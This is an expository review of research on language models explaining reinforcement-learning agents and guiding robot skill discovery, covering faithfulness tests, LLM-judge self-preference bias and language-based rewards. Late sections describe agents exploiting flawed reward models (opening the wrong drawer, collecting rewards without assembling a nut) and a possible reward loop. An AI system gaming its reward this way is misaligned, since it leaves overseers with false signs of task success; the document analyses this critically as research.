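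In Ant Fall, GPT o3-mini did badly on the part of the route after the block. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to account for how the block changes the setting. The prompt may have contributed. It includes an explanation that the block can bridge the pit and an instruction to check that each move is possible, but its list of neighbouring regions has no link between the two sides, so the model had to add that link itself.

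Eleven people looked at the four maps and wrote instructions to suit each one. The most surprising result was that, on the finer maps, instructions written for the coarsest map generally scored higher than those written for the finer maps themselves, even though instructions should work best on the map they were written for. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT o3-mini was following surface patterns in the wording and not really using the regions.

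The instructions themselves may be another explanation. "Go right, then up, then left" is correct on every map, but one participant wrote "Move right across three regions, then move up across five regions". On the finest maze map, an Ant going right passes through three regions along the bottom row, counting the one it starts in, but five along the row above. Even a model with a perfect grasp of the regions could go wrong with an instruction like that.

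Ma and colleagues warn against relying on generated language to work out or check how an agent makes decisions. This is sensible advice, though their experiment tested how models translate instructions and didn't examine any of the Ant's decisions.

### Different policies, same trajectories

Better sampling and better categories can make a summary of a trajectory more accurate, but they can't show what the policy would do in states the robot never reached. Two policies that differ only in those states can produce identical recordings.

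Suppose two deterministic policies, π₁ and π₂, choose the same action in every state the robot reaches under π₁. If both start from the same state in the same simulator, their first actions match, so the simulator produces the same next state, and this repeats until the end of the run. SySLLM's input consists only of recordings of such runs and a description of the task, so it would receive the same prompt for both policies. A summariser with that input cannot tell the policies apart, however good its language model is.

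The agent with the two coloured doors shows how this could matter. SySLLM's summary has it opening the red door before the blue one, "optimizing reward accumulation". Suppose that the red door was on the left in every level:

| Level | Policy that opens the red door first | Policy that opens the left door first |
|---|---|---|
| Red door on the left | red, then blue | red, then blue |
| Red door on the right | red, then blue | blue, then red |

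If only the levels in the top row occur, both policies produce the same trajectories and earn the same reward. "It opens the red door first" is then a correct summary of both, but it doesn't show whether the agent responds to the colour or the side. The remark about reward also fits both policies, so it doesn't distinguish them.

More recordings would probably have shown the Ant's rare fall, but they wouldn't help here, just as they wouldn't help when the goal was always in the south. Admoni and colleagues suggest that a future version could let people ask questions about an agent, including what it would have done in other circumstances. If someone asked about a red door on the right, the answer from a model with only the old recordings would be a guess.

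## Does the explanation come from the robot's data or from the model's expectations?

When a robot's recorded behaviour fits several explanations, a language model will usually still give one of them. It may give the one that matches what robots normally do in that kind of task. For example, a model trained on many texts about search and rescue will probably expect a rescue robot to rescue people. Statisticians call an expectation held before looking at the data a prior.

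The model's expectations are often right, which makes their influence hard to notice. If the robot does rescue people as it finds them, an explanation based on those expectations may match one based on the data word for word. The two differ only when the robot does something unexpected, which is also when people most want an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues built a test around such cases. They needed to know the agents' real reasons, so they used hand-written policies instead of trained ones. In their search-and-rescue grid of 20 rooms, the engineer works with a medic that rescues victims, some of whom are under the rubble. Both agents follow one of three policies, which are Search (explore every room first), Rescue (clear rubble and rescue victims on sight) and Fixed (follow a set route, ignoring rubble and victims).

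### A decision tree between the policy and the model

The method starts by copying the policy into a decision tree, which maps a state to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. One small mistake by the tree can soon lead to states that the original policy never visited, so the training algorithm, DAgger, also collects examples from the states that the tree reaches by itself.

To explain an action, a program follows the tree from the top down to that action and writes each answer along the way as a line of text, such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". The language model receives this path, the action, a description of the task, a note on how to interpret the path and three worked examples.

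Much of the information comes from what the path doesn't check. Suppose the engineer moves east although rubble is visible nearby. If the path to that move only checks which rooms are unexplored, the rubble didn't affect the tree's choice, and the model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

But the path describes the tree, which is an imperfect copy of the policy. Over 5,000 episodes, the tree chose the same action as the engineer's Search policy 83 per cent of the time. The system doesn't explain an action when the two disagree, so about one in six of the engineer's actions would go unexplained, possibly including the strangest ones. Even when they agree on the action, the tree may have reached it for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues could check the reasons against the policies' rules, but a trained neural network would have no such list of rules.

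### Eighteen out of 20, and none

The researchers compared GPT-4's explanations when it received the path, a sample of raw state-action pairs from the same policy, or no information about the policy's behaviour beyond the state and action it had to explain. A human expert scored 20 explanations for each combination of policy, type of state and input, half of them about the engineer and half about the medic.

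The most important states were ambiguous ones like the engineer's move east from (1, 0), where Search and Rescue differ only at the next step. These are the shares of explanations that identified the agent's strategy:

| Policy and type of state | Path | Raw pairs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
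| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

In the ambiguous states under Search, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when given the path and in none when given raw pairs. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate with raw pairs is zero. If that rate were 14 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no correct answers in 20 cases.

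Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 assumed the agents were rescuing, and its predictions fit this conclusion. After each explanation, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the agent's next action. With raw pairs, it was right 5 per cent of the time in the ambiguous Search states, while random guesses among the five possible actions would be right about 20 per cent of the time. A model that always expected a rescuer would do worse than chance in these states, because a rescuer's next action there differs from a searcher's.

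The prompt may have strengthened GPT-4's assumption that the engineer was heading for rubble. A human expert wrote the prompt's worked examples without knowing which policy was acting. In the published example from Search, the engineer moves north from room (2, 2), and the expert explains that it is probably heading for rubble in room (1, 1). But the move also brings it closer to room (1, 0), which is unexplored and is where a searcher would want to go. If the paper labelled the example correctly, the expert made the same assumption as GPT-4, and GPT-4 was then given that explanation as an example to follow. The prompt that included the path had a similar example about rubble, so the path seems to have outweighed both the assumption and the example.

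The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also differed. The version with the path included a reminder that the agent might not be acting optimally, which the published version with raw pairs lacks. This reminder could have helped GPT-4 recognise the Fixed policy in particular.

These experiments all used simple grid worlds and models that are now old, including GPT-4. The raw pairs were hard to read, since each state was a block of 100 ones and zeros, five for each room. A current model might well find the searching pattern in them. But given only an ambiguous state and a single action, the best possible answer would be that the agent could be searching or rescuing.

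A model can also explain behaviour well by assuming that it is normal. In Pacman, the agent eats pellets and avoids ghosts much as anyone would expect. When GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanations by correctness, it put those written without any behaviour data first 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those based on the path.

### What the participants accepted

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly college students. Participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the path, GPT-4 given the raw pairs, a template that listed the path, or a human expert.

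People predicted significantly better with GPT-4's path-based explanations than with the raw-pair explanations, the template or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix match these ratios to different comparisons. People's predictions with the path-based explanations were not significantly better or worse than with the expert's. That comparison depended on only 16 cases in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

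The results changed when participants chose which explanation they found more helpful. They preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, but showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over the raw-pair ones, even though the path-based ones had helped them far more. In interviews, some said they knew that a raw-pair explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent.

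The participants also marked any information they thought was false. Their marks had no significant link to the actual hallucinations, but the estimate was very uncertain. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean no link, and its standard error gives a 95 per cent range from about 0.26 to 10. The result therefore doesn't rule out that people notice hallucinations fairly often.

### Is "faithful enough to be useful" enough?

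Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the policy's real decision process. They argue that an explanation "only needs to be faithful enough to be *useful*", which depends on its purpose and audience. People explain the behaviour of pets and other people with rough mental models that are often good enough to plan around.

The prediction results support this defence. Someone who works beside the engineer may only need to know which way the robot will go next, and the path-based explanations helped with that. It would be unreasonable to reject them because they don't describe every step of the policy's calculation.

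But people are poor judges of how useful an explanation has been. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 participants who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. GPT-4 was explaining its own answers rather than a robot's behaviour, but the same gap between confidence and accuracy could appear with robots.

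Better predictions are stronger evidence, but even these can come from a false explanation. Given raw pairs from the Fixed policy, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65 per cent of the next actions but identified the strategy only 5 per cent of the time. It based its predictions on the agent's repeated moves north and south, and on the fact that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north. Given the path instead, GPT-4 explained this policy better but correctly predicted only 40 per cent of the next actions.

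*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For the engineer, this would mean asking where the robot would go if the rubble were in another room. Zhang and colleagues' participants didn't have to answer such questions, because they predicted the next step of an unaltered run.

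The difference matters when somebody uses the explanation for something other than predicting the next step. Suppose the engineer is moving east towards both a pile of rubble and an unexplored room. A supervisor who reads that it is going to clear the rubble will correctly predict the next step east. But if the engineer is following Search, it will pass the rubble and explore every remaining room first. The supervisor might therefore not send anyone else to the people under the rubble. The explanation was faithful enough for predicting one step but not for making that decision. Calling an explanation useful is a good defence of it only for uses that somebody has tested.

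### Hiding the name of the game

A model's expectations can also come from knowing a particular game. Researchers reuse the same few simulated tasks, so a language model may have read many descriptions of how agents fail in them. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explained failures from the record or from memory of such descriptions.

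The study collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and 44 from Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land upright between two markers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 each explained every failure once from a short prompt and once from a long prompt that included the game's documentation, giving 546 explanations in total.

One of the published Lunar Lander records contains details that an explanation could use. The spacecraft is leaning by 0.51 radians (29 degrees) at the start of the record and by 2.06 radians (118 degrees) at the end. By then it has tipped past horizontal, and the agent is still firing the main engine, which pushes the spacecraft partly towards the ground. A model could hardly explain this without using the record. But it could write "It came down too fast" without using the data, since that would suit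 many crashes in the game.

A model's prior knowledge of a game can also make its explanations more accurate. The ice in Frozen Lake is slippery, so the agent sometimes moves sideways instead of in the direction it chose. The published short prompt doesn't mention this. If an agent fell into a hole because it slipped, a model given only that prompt would need prior knowledge of the game to explain the fall correctly.

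For the main test, the researchers disguised Lunar Lander by removing every mention of its name and reversing the representation of the state. The three models then explained the 44 landing failures again, which added 132 explanations. GPT-5 scored each explanation, judging correctness by comparing it with one written by a person. With the game disguised, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The paper plots these changes but doesn't give their exact sizes.

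GPT-5's and Llama's explanations scored higher for conciseness and helpfulness but lower for correctness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that these two models had relied partly on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 drew more directly on the record.

That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. A model can infer from the name "Lunar Lander" what counts as success and which way a positive angle leans, so hiding the name removes useful information along with any remembered account of typical crashes. Reversing the state may also make it harder to read. Either change could lower correctness even for a model that had been using the record carefully. DeepSeek-R1's improvement is harder to explain this way, though it might come from a simpler prompt.

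The disguise was also mild, as the researchers admit. The forces on the spacecraft stayed the same, and a model might still have recognised the game from them. If so, the test would underestimate how much the models relied on memory. A stronger test could change the game's rules so that the remembered explanation becomes false, and it would be worth running routinely.

The longer prompts generally lowered the scores, mainly because the answers became less concise and followed the instructions less closely. Only Llama's explanations became more correct with the documentation. Extra background can help a weak model understand a task, but it doesn't add information about what this agent did.

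### When the judge is one of the models

GPT-5 scored its own explanations as well as those of the two other models. One of the researchers reviewed all of the scored explanations and found GPT-5's scoring mostly reliable. But because only one person did this review, nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

A model may score its own work highly because it is biased or because the work is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separated these explanations by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with the combined verdict of three other models. One large model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answers 52.3 per cent of the time, while the other judges chose them 54.5 per cent of the time, so it slightly underrated its own answers. Small models were far more biased. A model with half a billion weights chose its own answers 41.7 percentage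 points more often than the other judges did, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

The bias can also go the other way. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured it in 20 models, using pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally. They calculated

bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often it picks a given answer when neither is its own),

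and counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, this was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, a strong preference for its own answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, a strong preference for other models' answers. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. GPT-5's chat version was one of the two judges that scored the answers, so Yang and colleagues didn't measure its own bias. We therefore don't know whether GPT-5 would have favoured its own explanations of the crashes or marked them down.

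This uncertainty affects some of Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' results more than others. It makes GPT-5's small lead over DeepSeek-R1 hard to trust. But suppose GPT-5 adds the same bonus, b, to all of its own explanations. The change when the game is disguised is then

(disguised quality + b) − (original quality + b) = disguised quality − original quality,

and the bonus cancels out. The fall in GPT-5's correctness could still be misleading if the disguise changed the bias, for example by altering GPT-5's style enough that it no longer recognised its own writing.

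Even if the judge doesn't favour the writer, it may approve a false explanation because both expect the same thing, such as spacecraft crashing from excessive speed. The human-written comparison should reduce this risk for correctness, as long as the person who wrote it understood the crash.

### A score that assumes the agent wants to land

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) also used Lunar Lander, along with the pole-balancing task Cartpole, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They had seven language models explain trained agents' actions in 15 states from each task. The prompt contained the state, the action and numerical estimates of how much each part of the state had contributed to the choice.

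The prompt also listed the effects of each engine and warned against "common pitfalls", such as assuming that the left engine corrects a positive tilt when in fact it corrects a negative one. The researchers evidently expected models to make this mistake even with the correct rule in front of them. (Lu and colleagues saw something similar when models took action 0 in MountainCar to mean "no acceleration", despite the prompt's definition.)

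Human experts gave each explanation a soundness score from 0 to 2. An explanation scored 2 if it correctly described what the action did and how this served the agent's goal, and 0 if it contained an error or contradicted the goal. These are some of the average scores when each model wrote a single explanation without revising it:

| Model | Cartpole | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
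| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 |

The two reasoning models made almost no mistakes, so the best models of the time could already handle the physics of a small spacecraft. GPT-4o scored 1.84 on Lunar Lander when it could criticise and revise its explanations several times. Training the small Llama model on 500 good examples for each task raised its Lunar Lander score from 0.48 to 1.90.

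However, the scoring assumes that the agent is pursuing the task's goal. Belouadah and colleagues say that the explanation "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" deserves 0 because it contradicts the goal. But a badly trained agent might have learned to move away from the pad in certain states. A true explanation of that behaviour would score 0, while a false one saying that the agent was trying to land could score 2. The same rule would have rewarded "it runs right to get the coin" as an explanation of the agent that ignored the coin.

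A second score, for fidelity, measured whether the explanation mentioned the parts of the state that had contributed most. The prompt already listed these contributions, so a model could do well by repeating the largest ones and giving a sensible account of them. Neither score tested whether changing the state would change what the agent did.

The researchers also used three language models as judges, with the majority deciding. The judges recognised 66 per cent of the 38 unsound explanations and accepted about 18 per cent as fully sound. They recognised only one of the 12 borderline cases. Some explanations got full marks because they were fluent and partly correct, even though the rest was vague. The abstract gives the judges' agreement with the experts as 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the detailed results give 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity.

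Judges also marked some correct explanations as wrong because of their wording. One treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". This problem largely disappeared when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. A judge from another family may therefore avoid one bias but make more of these errors.

### Three agents in the same world

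A better test would use trained agents that behave differently in the same world, so that general knowledge of the world can't be enough to explain each agent's behaviour. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this by training three neural networks to play Crafter, a Minecraft-like game: one was rewarded for finding diamonds, one was rewarded for collecting a large inventory, and one lost reward for attacking monsters.

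The language model Qwen3-32B answered 41 questions about these agents, such as why one made a pickaxe instead of a sword. To score an answer, another run of Qwen3-32B turned it into five predictions. Each prediction specified a change to the state and the action the agent should then take if the explanation was right. A program made the change, ran the agent's policy and checked the action. The faithfulness score was the share of correct predictions.

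| How the model produced its explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools, then tests of the draft's claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Even without tools, the model received a description of the state, the agent's action and the policy's ratings of its best options. The model wrote nearly perfect prose from these, but only 14 per cent of the predictions that followed from that prose were correct. Adding tools, including estimates of each feature's importance and a summary of the episode's key moments, hardly helped, and neither did asking the model to reconsider its draft.

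The large improvement came from checking individual claims against the policy. To test a claim in the draft that the agent had made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the model could remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still made the pickaxe. If the agent did, the model had to delete or rewrite the claim.

Each explanation led to its own predictions, some easier than others, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the statements were true. Kim and colleagues used one family of language models and no human readers. They also didn't check whether the same number of extra queries, made without any particular claim in mind, would have helped as much. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) takes a related approach. It extracts rules from generated explanations and assesses whether they are correct.

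In both these results and Zhang and colleagues', the models did much better with information that tied a particular claim to the policy, either a path with no mention of rubble or a test with the iron removed. Raw pairs left GPT-4 with the wrong strategy in every ambiguous Search state, and the output of several tools barely improved Qwen's explanations. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' long prompts fit this pattern, since the added documentation described the game and not the agent. Belouadah and colleagues' near-perfect scores are the exception, but they come from two familiar tasks in which the agents probably behaved as expected.

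Kim and colleagues showed how much a familiar task can inflate a language model's score. They repeated their comparison on three widely used datasets about people, with simple classifiers in place of the game-playing agents. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method, while random explanations would score about 0.5. It had not been given a description of the data either. It could do this because the classifiers had learned much the same patterns as it would predict, such as a link between high glucose and diabetes.

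The researchers then removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers, so that the obvious explanation was no longer true. The average score without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. The score for explanations with tested claims stayed at about 0.7. The largest fall was on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. Removing the number of earlier crimes lowered the score without tools from 0.78 to 0.54, little better than chance.

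## What happens when the descriptions are used to train the robot?

Rho and colleagues' method rewards a robot for reaching states with different descriptions, so the sentence "The robot is located in the southern area" affects where an Ant learns to walk. An error in a description can therefore change what the robot learns, whereas mislabelling a finished policy misleads readers without changing the robot.

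### From two sentences to a reward

The method first turns each description into a vector, using a network trained to give sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The language distance between two states, s and s′, is one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors for their descriptions:

d(s, s′) = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖) = 1 − cos θ,

where e and e′ are the vectors and θ is the angle between them. Identical sentences have a distance of 0. Vectors 10 degrees apart have a distance of about 0.015, and vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

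A second network, φ, places every state on a map. The Ant's map has two dimensions, like its skill vector z. If the robot can get from s to s′ in one step, the map may not put them further apart than their language distance:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′).

The reward for that step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The reward is large when the step carries the robot far across the map in the direction of z. If the step moves the robot's point by (0.03, 0.04), the reward is 0.03 when z is (1, 0) and −0.03 when z is (−1, 0). Since the program draws z at random from all directions, the policy has to learn to reach a different part of the map for each direction.

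Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the rewards in an episode add up to

(φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z.

A robot that goes out and comes back therefore gets no reward. It has to finish far from where it started on the map, and distances on the map can only grow where the descriptions change.

Training enforces the limit on φ with a penalty that grows when φ breaks the limit. In the published pseudocode, the penalty compares the language distance with the square of the map distance. If implemented as written, this would allow a language distance of 0.01 to become a map distance of up to 0.1. The square may only be a mistake in the pseudocode, and it makes no difference when two descriptions are identical, because the limit is 0 either way.

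### Why the limit covers only neighbouring states

Language distance can make a detour shorter than the direct route, which an ordinary distance never does. Suppose three descriptions have vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The first is 0.5 from the second, and the second is 0.5 from the third, so the detour through the second totals 1, but the direct distance from the first to the third is 1.5. A measure like this can't give consistent distances across a whole map.

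Rho and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the limit only to states one step apart. They prove that the map distance between any two states is then at most the smallest total language distance along any route the robot could take between them. This smallest total does obey the rule about detours, because it is the minimum over all routes, including those with detours.

The proof also assumes without justification that the total is the same in both directions. That isn't always true, because an Ant can fall over in a way it can't reverse. But the map distance is the same in both directions, so it just has to be no larger than the smaller of the two totals.

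Limiting only single steps also has a practical advantage. The language distance between two vectors is never above 2, so a limit on every pair of states would confine the whole map to a width of 2. When the limit covers only single steps, small changes in description can add up to more than 2 over a long walk.

### Why the Ant has no reason to explore the south

The same sentence describes every southern state, so the language distance between any two neighbouring ones is 0. The map has to put them at the same point, and every step between them earns a reward of 0, whatever z is. The Ant may gain or lose reward when it crosses the line, where the sentence changes, but it can't earn any by going further.

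The south carries no penalty. Time spent there is simply wasted, because in the north the description keeps changing as the Ant moves.

To test this, Rho and colleagues trained four Ants with four prompts, each of which left a different half of the plane (north, south, east or west) open to explore. They then drew 150 random skills for each Ant and plotted the resulting paths, which stayed largely within the intended half. This is good evidence because the plots use the simulator's coordinates and don't depend on the descriptions being right.

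Rho and colleagues repeated the test with the Franka arm and its cube. The arm pushed the cube into the intended half of the table, but not to every part of that half. They suggest that pushing a cube a long way is harder to learn because the arm has to keep changing how it touches the cube.

In another experiment, the arm could push the cube in any direction. Over 200 random skills, it moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best of five other methods. Two of those methods reward skills that a second network can tell apart, and neither moved the cube. The other three, including METRA, reward distance measured in other ways, and all moved it at least a little.

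The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the other methods received all 16 numbers in the state with no indication of which ones mattered, while Rho and colleagues' prompt picked out the cube's position and its distance from the hand. A program that calculated those two things directly from the coordinates might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from language and how much from selecting the relevant information.

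Rho and colleagues also don't measure how often the descriptions were right, though they could have checked them against the simulator. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) did a similar check on a simpler task, in which language models judged which of two paths through a grid was better. Several small models did badly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which wrote code to count them, agreed with the true reward on all 100 pairs tested.

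### When the wording changes but the cube doesn't move

The sample answers from the two robot-arm prompts gave the same cube position as "0, 1.0" and "[0, 1.0]". The vectors for these two answers will probably differ slightly, so adding brackets can create language distance.

The robot-arm prompt includes the hand's position, so each new rounded position of the hand leads to a new query, even if the cube hasn't moved. Suppose the model alternates between the two forms as the hand moves, and that the language distance between them is 0.02 (an invented figure):

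| Rounded hand position | Cube's position in the description | Distance from previous description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1.0 | – |
| 2 | [0, 1.0] | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0, 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | [0, 1.0] | 0.02 |

If the hand can't skip a position in a single step, the map can put positions 1 and 4 as much as 0.06 apart. Over 50 steps, the limit would be 1. With a z of length 1, the arm could then earn a reward of up to 1 without touching the cube, whereas it would earn nothing if the descriptions were worded consistently.

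This is possible because the limit applies only to neighbouring states. Positions 1 and 3 have identical descriptions, so a limit on every pair would put them at the same point, and the hand could never get more than 0.02 from its start. Storing the descriptions doesn't help either, because it makes each variation permanent.

The arm learned to push the cube a long way, so differences in wording can't have dominated its training. But these differences could have rewarded some useless movements, and the results don't show how many.

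Other reward systems are also sensitive to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 against a written goal, then reworded the goal without changing its meaning. They counted a contradiction if the same recording scored 1 or 2 with one wording and 4 or 5 with another. When they only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1's scores were contradictory for 15 per cent of recordings. When they turned an instruction into a description of the desired result, or the reverse, this rose to 30 per cent. For a much smaller model trained specifically to score robots, the figures were 3 and 9 per cent.

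The opposite error can also occur, where a large change in the state barely changes the sentence. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but have very different results. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that similarity scores often stayed high when they added "do not" to an instruction or reversed the recording. They tested models that compare text with images or video, so the effect may be weaker for pairs of sentences. Still, language distance is not guaranteed to grow in proportion to how far the cube has moved.

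### Scoring states instead of describing them

Foundation-model-guided skill discovery (FoG), the method of Yang and colleagues, steers a robot without a sentence for each state. It starts from METRA, which allows every step to cover a map distance of up to 1, and multiplies the reward by a score, f:

r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

For the Ant, code written by a language model sets f to 1 in the north and 0 in the south, so the Ant again gets no reward in the south. It learned to go north, whereas METRA's Ant went in every direction. FoG's HalfCheetah never flipped in three training runs, while METRA's flipped 56, 56 and 83 per cent of the time.

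In FoG, unlike in the other method, the rewards for going out and coming back do not cancel, so a robot could exploit them. With z pointing east, an Ant could walk east through the north for a reward, return west through the south without a penalty, and repeat. On an open plane it would do better to keep walking east, but in a walled room the loop might be worthwhile.

The published HalfCheetah code shows how easily a scoring rule can go wrong. Its rule returns 1 when the robot has flipped, as the request specified, so Yang and colleagues presumably reversed it before using it as f. But the rule checks only for large positive angles, so it would miss a flip in the other direction. If they used the same check to count flips, their count would have missed those flips too.

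To find out how much accuracy matters, Yang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the scores in an image-based version of the cheetah task. The robot flipped more often as more scores were reversed, but it covered almost as much ground as before, even when each score had a 50 per cent chance of being reversed and so carried no information. Measuring how varied the skills are would not have shown that the scores were useless.

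Random errors near a boundary seem to do less harm. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) guided an Ant north using only 40 labelled stretches of movement, each 20 states long. A program labelled them using the Ant's true positions. The score adds a point for each safe square the Ant visits and subtracts one for each unsafe square. The Ant scored 1,333 with correct labels and 1,084 with random labels in a band around the boundary. METRA, with no guidance, scored −1,426. An Ant can therefore be kept in half of a plane without a sentence for every state or perfect labels.

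### Robots that learned the labeller's mistakes

Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a robot can learn to produce whatever the labeller wrongly approves. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two models that score videos of robots against an instruction, supplied the rewards. For comparison, some training runs used the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete. Before this training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one instead in 14.1 per cent. These are the changes in percentage points:

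| Source of the reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all three rewards appeared to work. Robometer also seemed accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

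Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing each outcome's score with the scores of the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing almost nothing, so in many cases where the robot had done almost nothing, training led it to open the wrong drawer instead. On a real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained with the simulator's measure.

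A state description could cause the same problem. "The drawer is open" would be true whichever drawer was open, so with a reward based on that sentence, the robot would be rewarded for opening either one.

Sometimes the robot learns only to exploit the model's mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent that had to assemble a nut collected high rewards from a vision-language model without completing the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of the kind of error that makes this possible. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel.

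Training on a model's judgements can also work well. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the movements of four-legged robots on several separate criteria. In four simulated settings, policies trained only on these comparisons did about as well as, or better than, those trained on rewards designed by experts.

### If the label shaped the skill, what does their agreement show?

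A label that matches a skill is weaker evidence when the label helped to produce the skill. For example, a model might drop the minus sign whenever an Ant's y is between −10 and 0. It would then describe that southern strip as northern, using a different sentence for each position, so training would reward the Ant for exploring it. If the same model described the finished skills, it would report that they stay in the north. The labels and skills would agree perfectly even though the Ant had been walking in the south.

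Rho and colleagues' plots of the robot arm's map have a milder form of this problem. The path on the map lengthens when the cube moves and stops lengthening when the cube is still. This mostly shows that training enforced its limit, because the limit stops the map from stretching unless the description changes, and the prompt makes the description depend largely on the cube. Rho and colleagues instead take the pattern as a sign that language distance is a meaningful measure of difference.

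Agreement isn't guaranteed, however, because training can fail, as it partly did when the arm left some of its half of the table uncovered. The half-plane experiment also doesn't rely on the model's own descriptions. When Rho and colleagues changed the prompt, the Ant's coordinates changed too, which is strong evidence that the descriptions can steer what a robot learns.

It also supports the explanation that this Ant learned to stay in the north because its prompt used a single sentence for the whole south. But the finished policy never receives that sentence, so rewriting the prompt after training would not change the Ant's behaviour.

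The experiment also doesn't show which of the policy's inputs keep the Ant in the north. One policy might use the y-coordinate and turn back near the line. Another might ignore y and have learned only skills that head west, north, east or somewhere in between. If every run starts at the origin, both policies will fill the northern half of the plot, but "It avoids the southern area" would be a good explanation only of the first. To tell them apart, someone could run a skill that walks east and push the Ant a few metres south of the line partway through. The first policy should bring it back north, while the second should carry on east through the south.

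One way to reduce the circularity is to keep the descriptions out of training. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, two years after Rho's work on language-guided skills. They write that describing all the states a robot explores becomes less practical as the robot grows more complex. An earlier successor to that work, *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, replaced the sentences with recorded movements for a humanoid whose state has 359 numbers. In the 2026 method, robots develop five or six skills by playing simple games, such as pushing an opponent out of a ring, against earlier versions of themselves.

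Language distance was used only in the evaluation. A Gemini model described videos of each skill, and the researchers averaged the distances between the descriptions. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best alternative on the Ant and on a humanoid, and 28 per cent higher on a robot arm. This result is less circular because the descriptions were not used to create the skills. But hallucinated differences or varied wording can still inflate the scores, which depend only on how much the descriptions differ.

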